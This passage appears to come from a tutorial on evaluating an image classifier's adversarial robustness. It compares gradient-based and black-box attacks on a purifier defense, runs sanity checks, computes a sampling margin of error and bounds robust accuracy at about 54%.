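| D. PGD with BPDA, 100 steps | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| E. As D, with the margin loss, 1,000 steps and 10 starts | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| F. Images made on the classifier alone | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| G. Targeted Auto-PGD with BPDA, nine wrong classes | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Attack B rarely succeeds, and doubling its steps doesn't help. But random noise does slightly better and Square Attack does far better, so the problem must be attack B's gradients, which rounding has made zero. In attack D, the team uses BPDA only for the rounding and keeps the denoising network's real gradient, which avoids Sabre's mistake. Attack D succeeds more often than Square Attack overall, but it fails on seven images where earlier attacks succeeded. The team examines those seven before choosing the settings for attack E.

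The team then reports its checks. Doubling attack E to 2,000 steps breaks no additional images. Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows and reaches zero at 64/255. In the planted-example test, attack B succeeds on 2% of images, attack E on 98% and random changes on 9%. If the purifier added random noise, the team would also have to average gradients over the noise and report how many fresh draws it used to score each saved image.

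The final score has a sampling error, because another 1,000 images would give a slightly different result. For 54%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 points either way. Using all 10,000 test images would reduce it to about 1 point. This margin covers only the choice of images. It doesn't allow for a better attack, which could lower the score by any amount.

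The team also needs to know whether the purifier helps. Under equally strong attacks, the classifier alone keeps 52.0% accuracy on the same images. Of these images, 75 are classified correctly only by the full system, and 55 only by the classifier without the purifier. The gain is therefore 2.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the purifier may have added nothing. The full system's clean accuracy is 7.8 points below the 95.8% of an ordinary network of the same design and 11.5 points below that of the best published model.

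The team can now claim that robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 is at most 54%, give or take 3 points, against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The team has no certificate, so the proven lower bound on robust accuracy is zero. It should publish the 1,000 attacked images along with the code and weights, so that anyone can check the perturbation budget and the labels without repeating the attacks.
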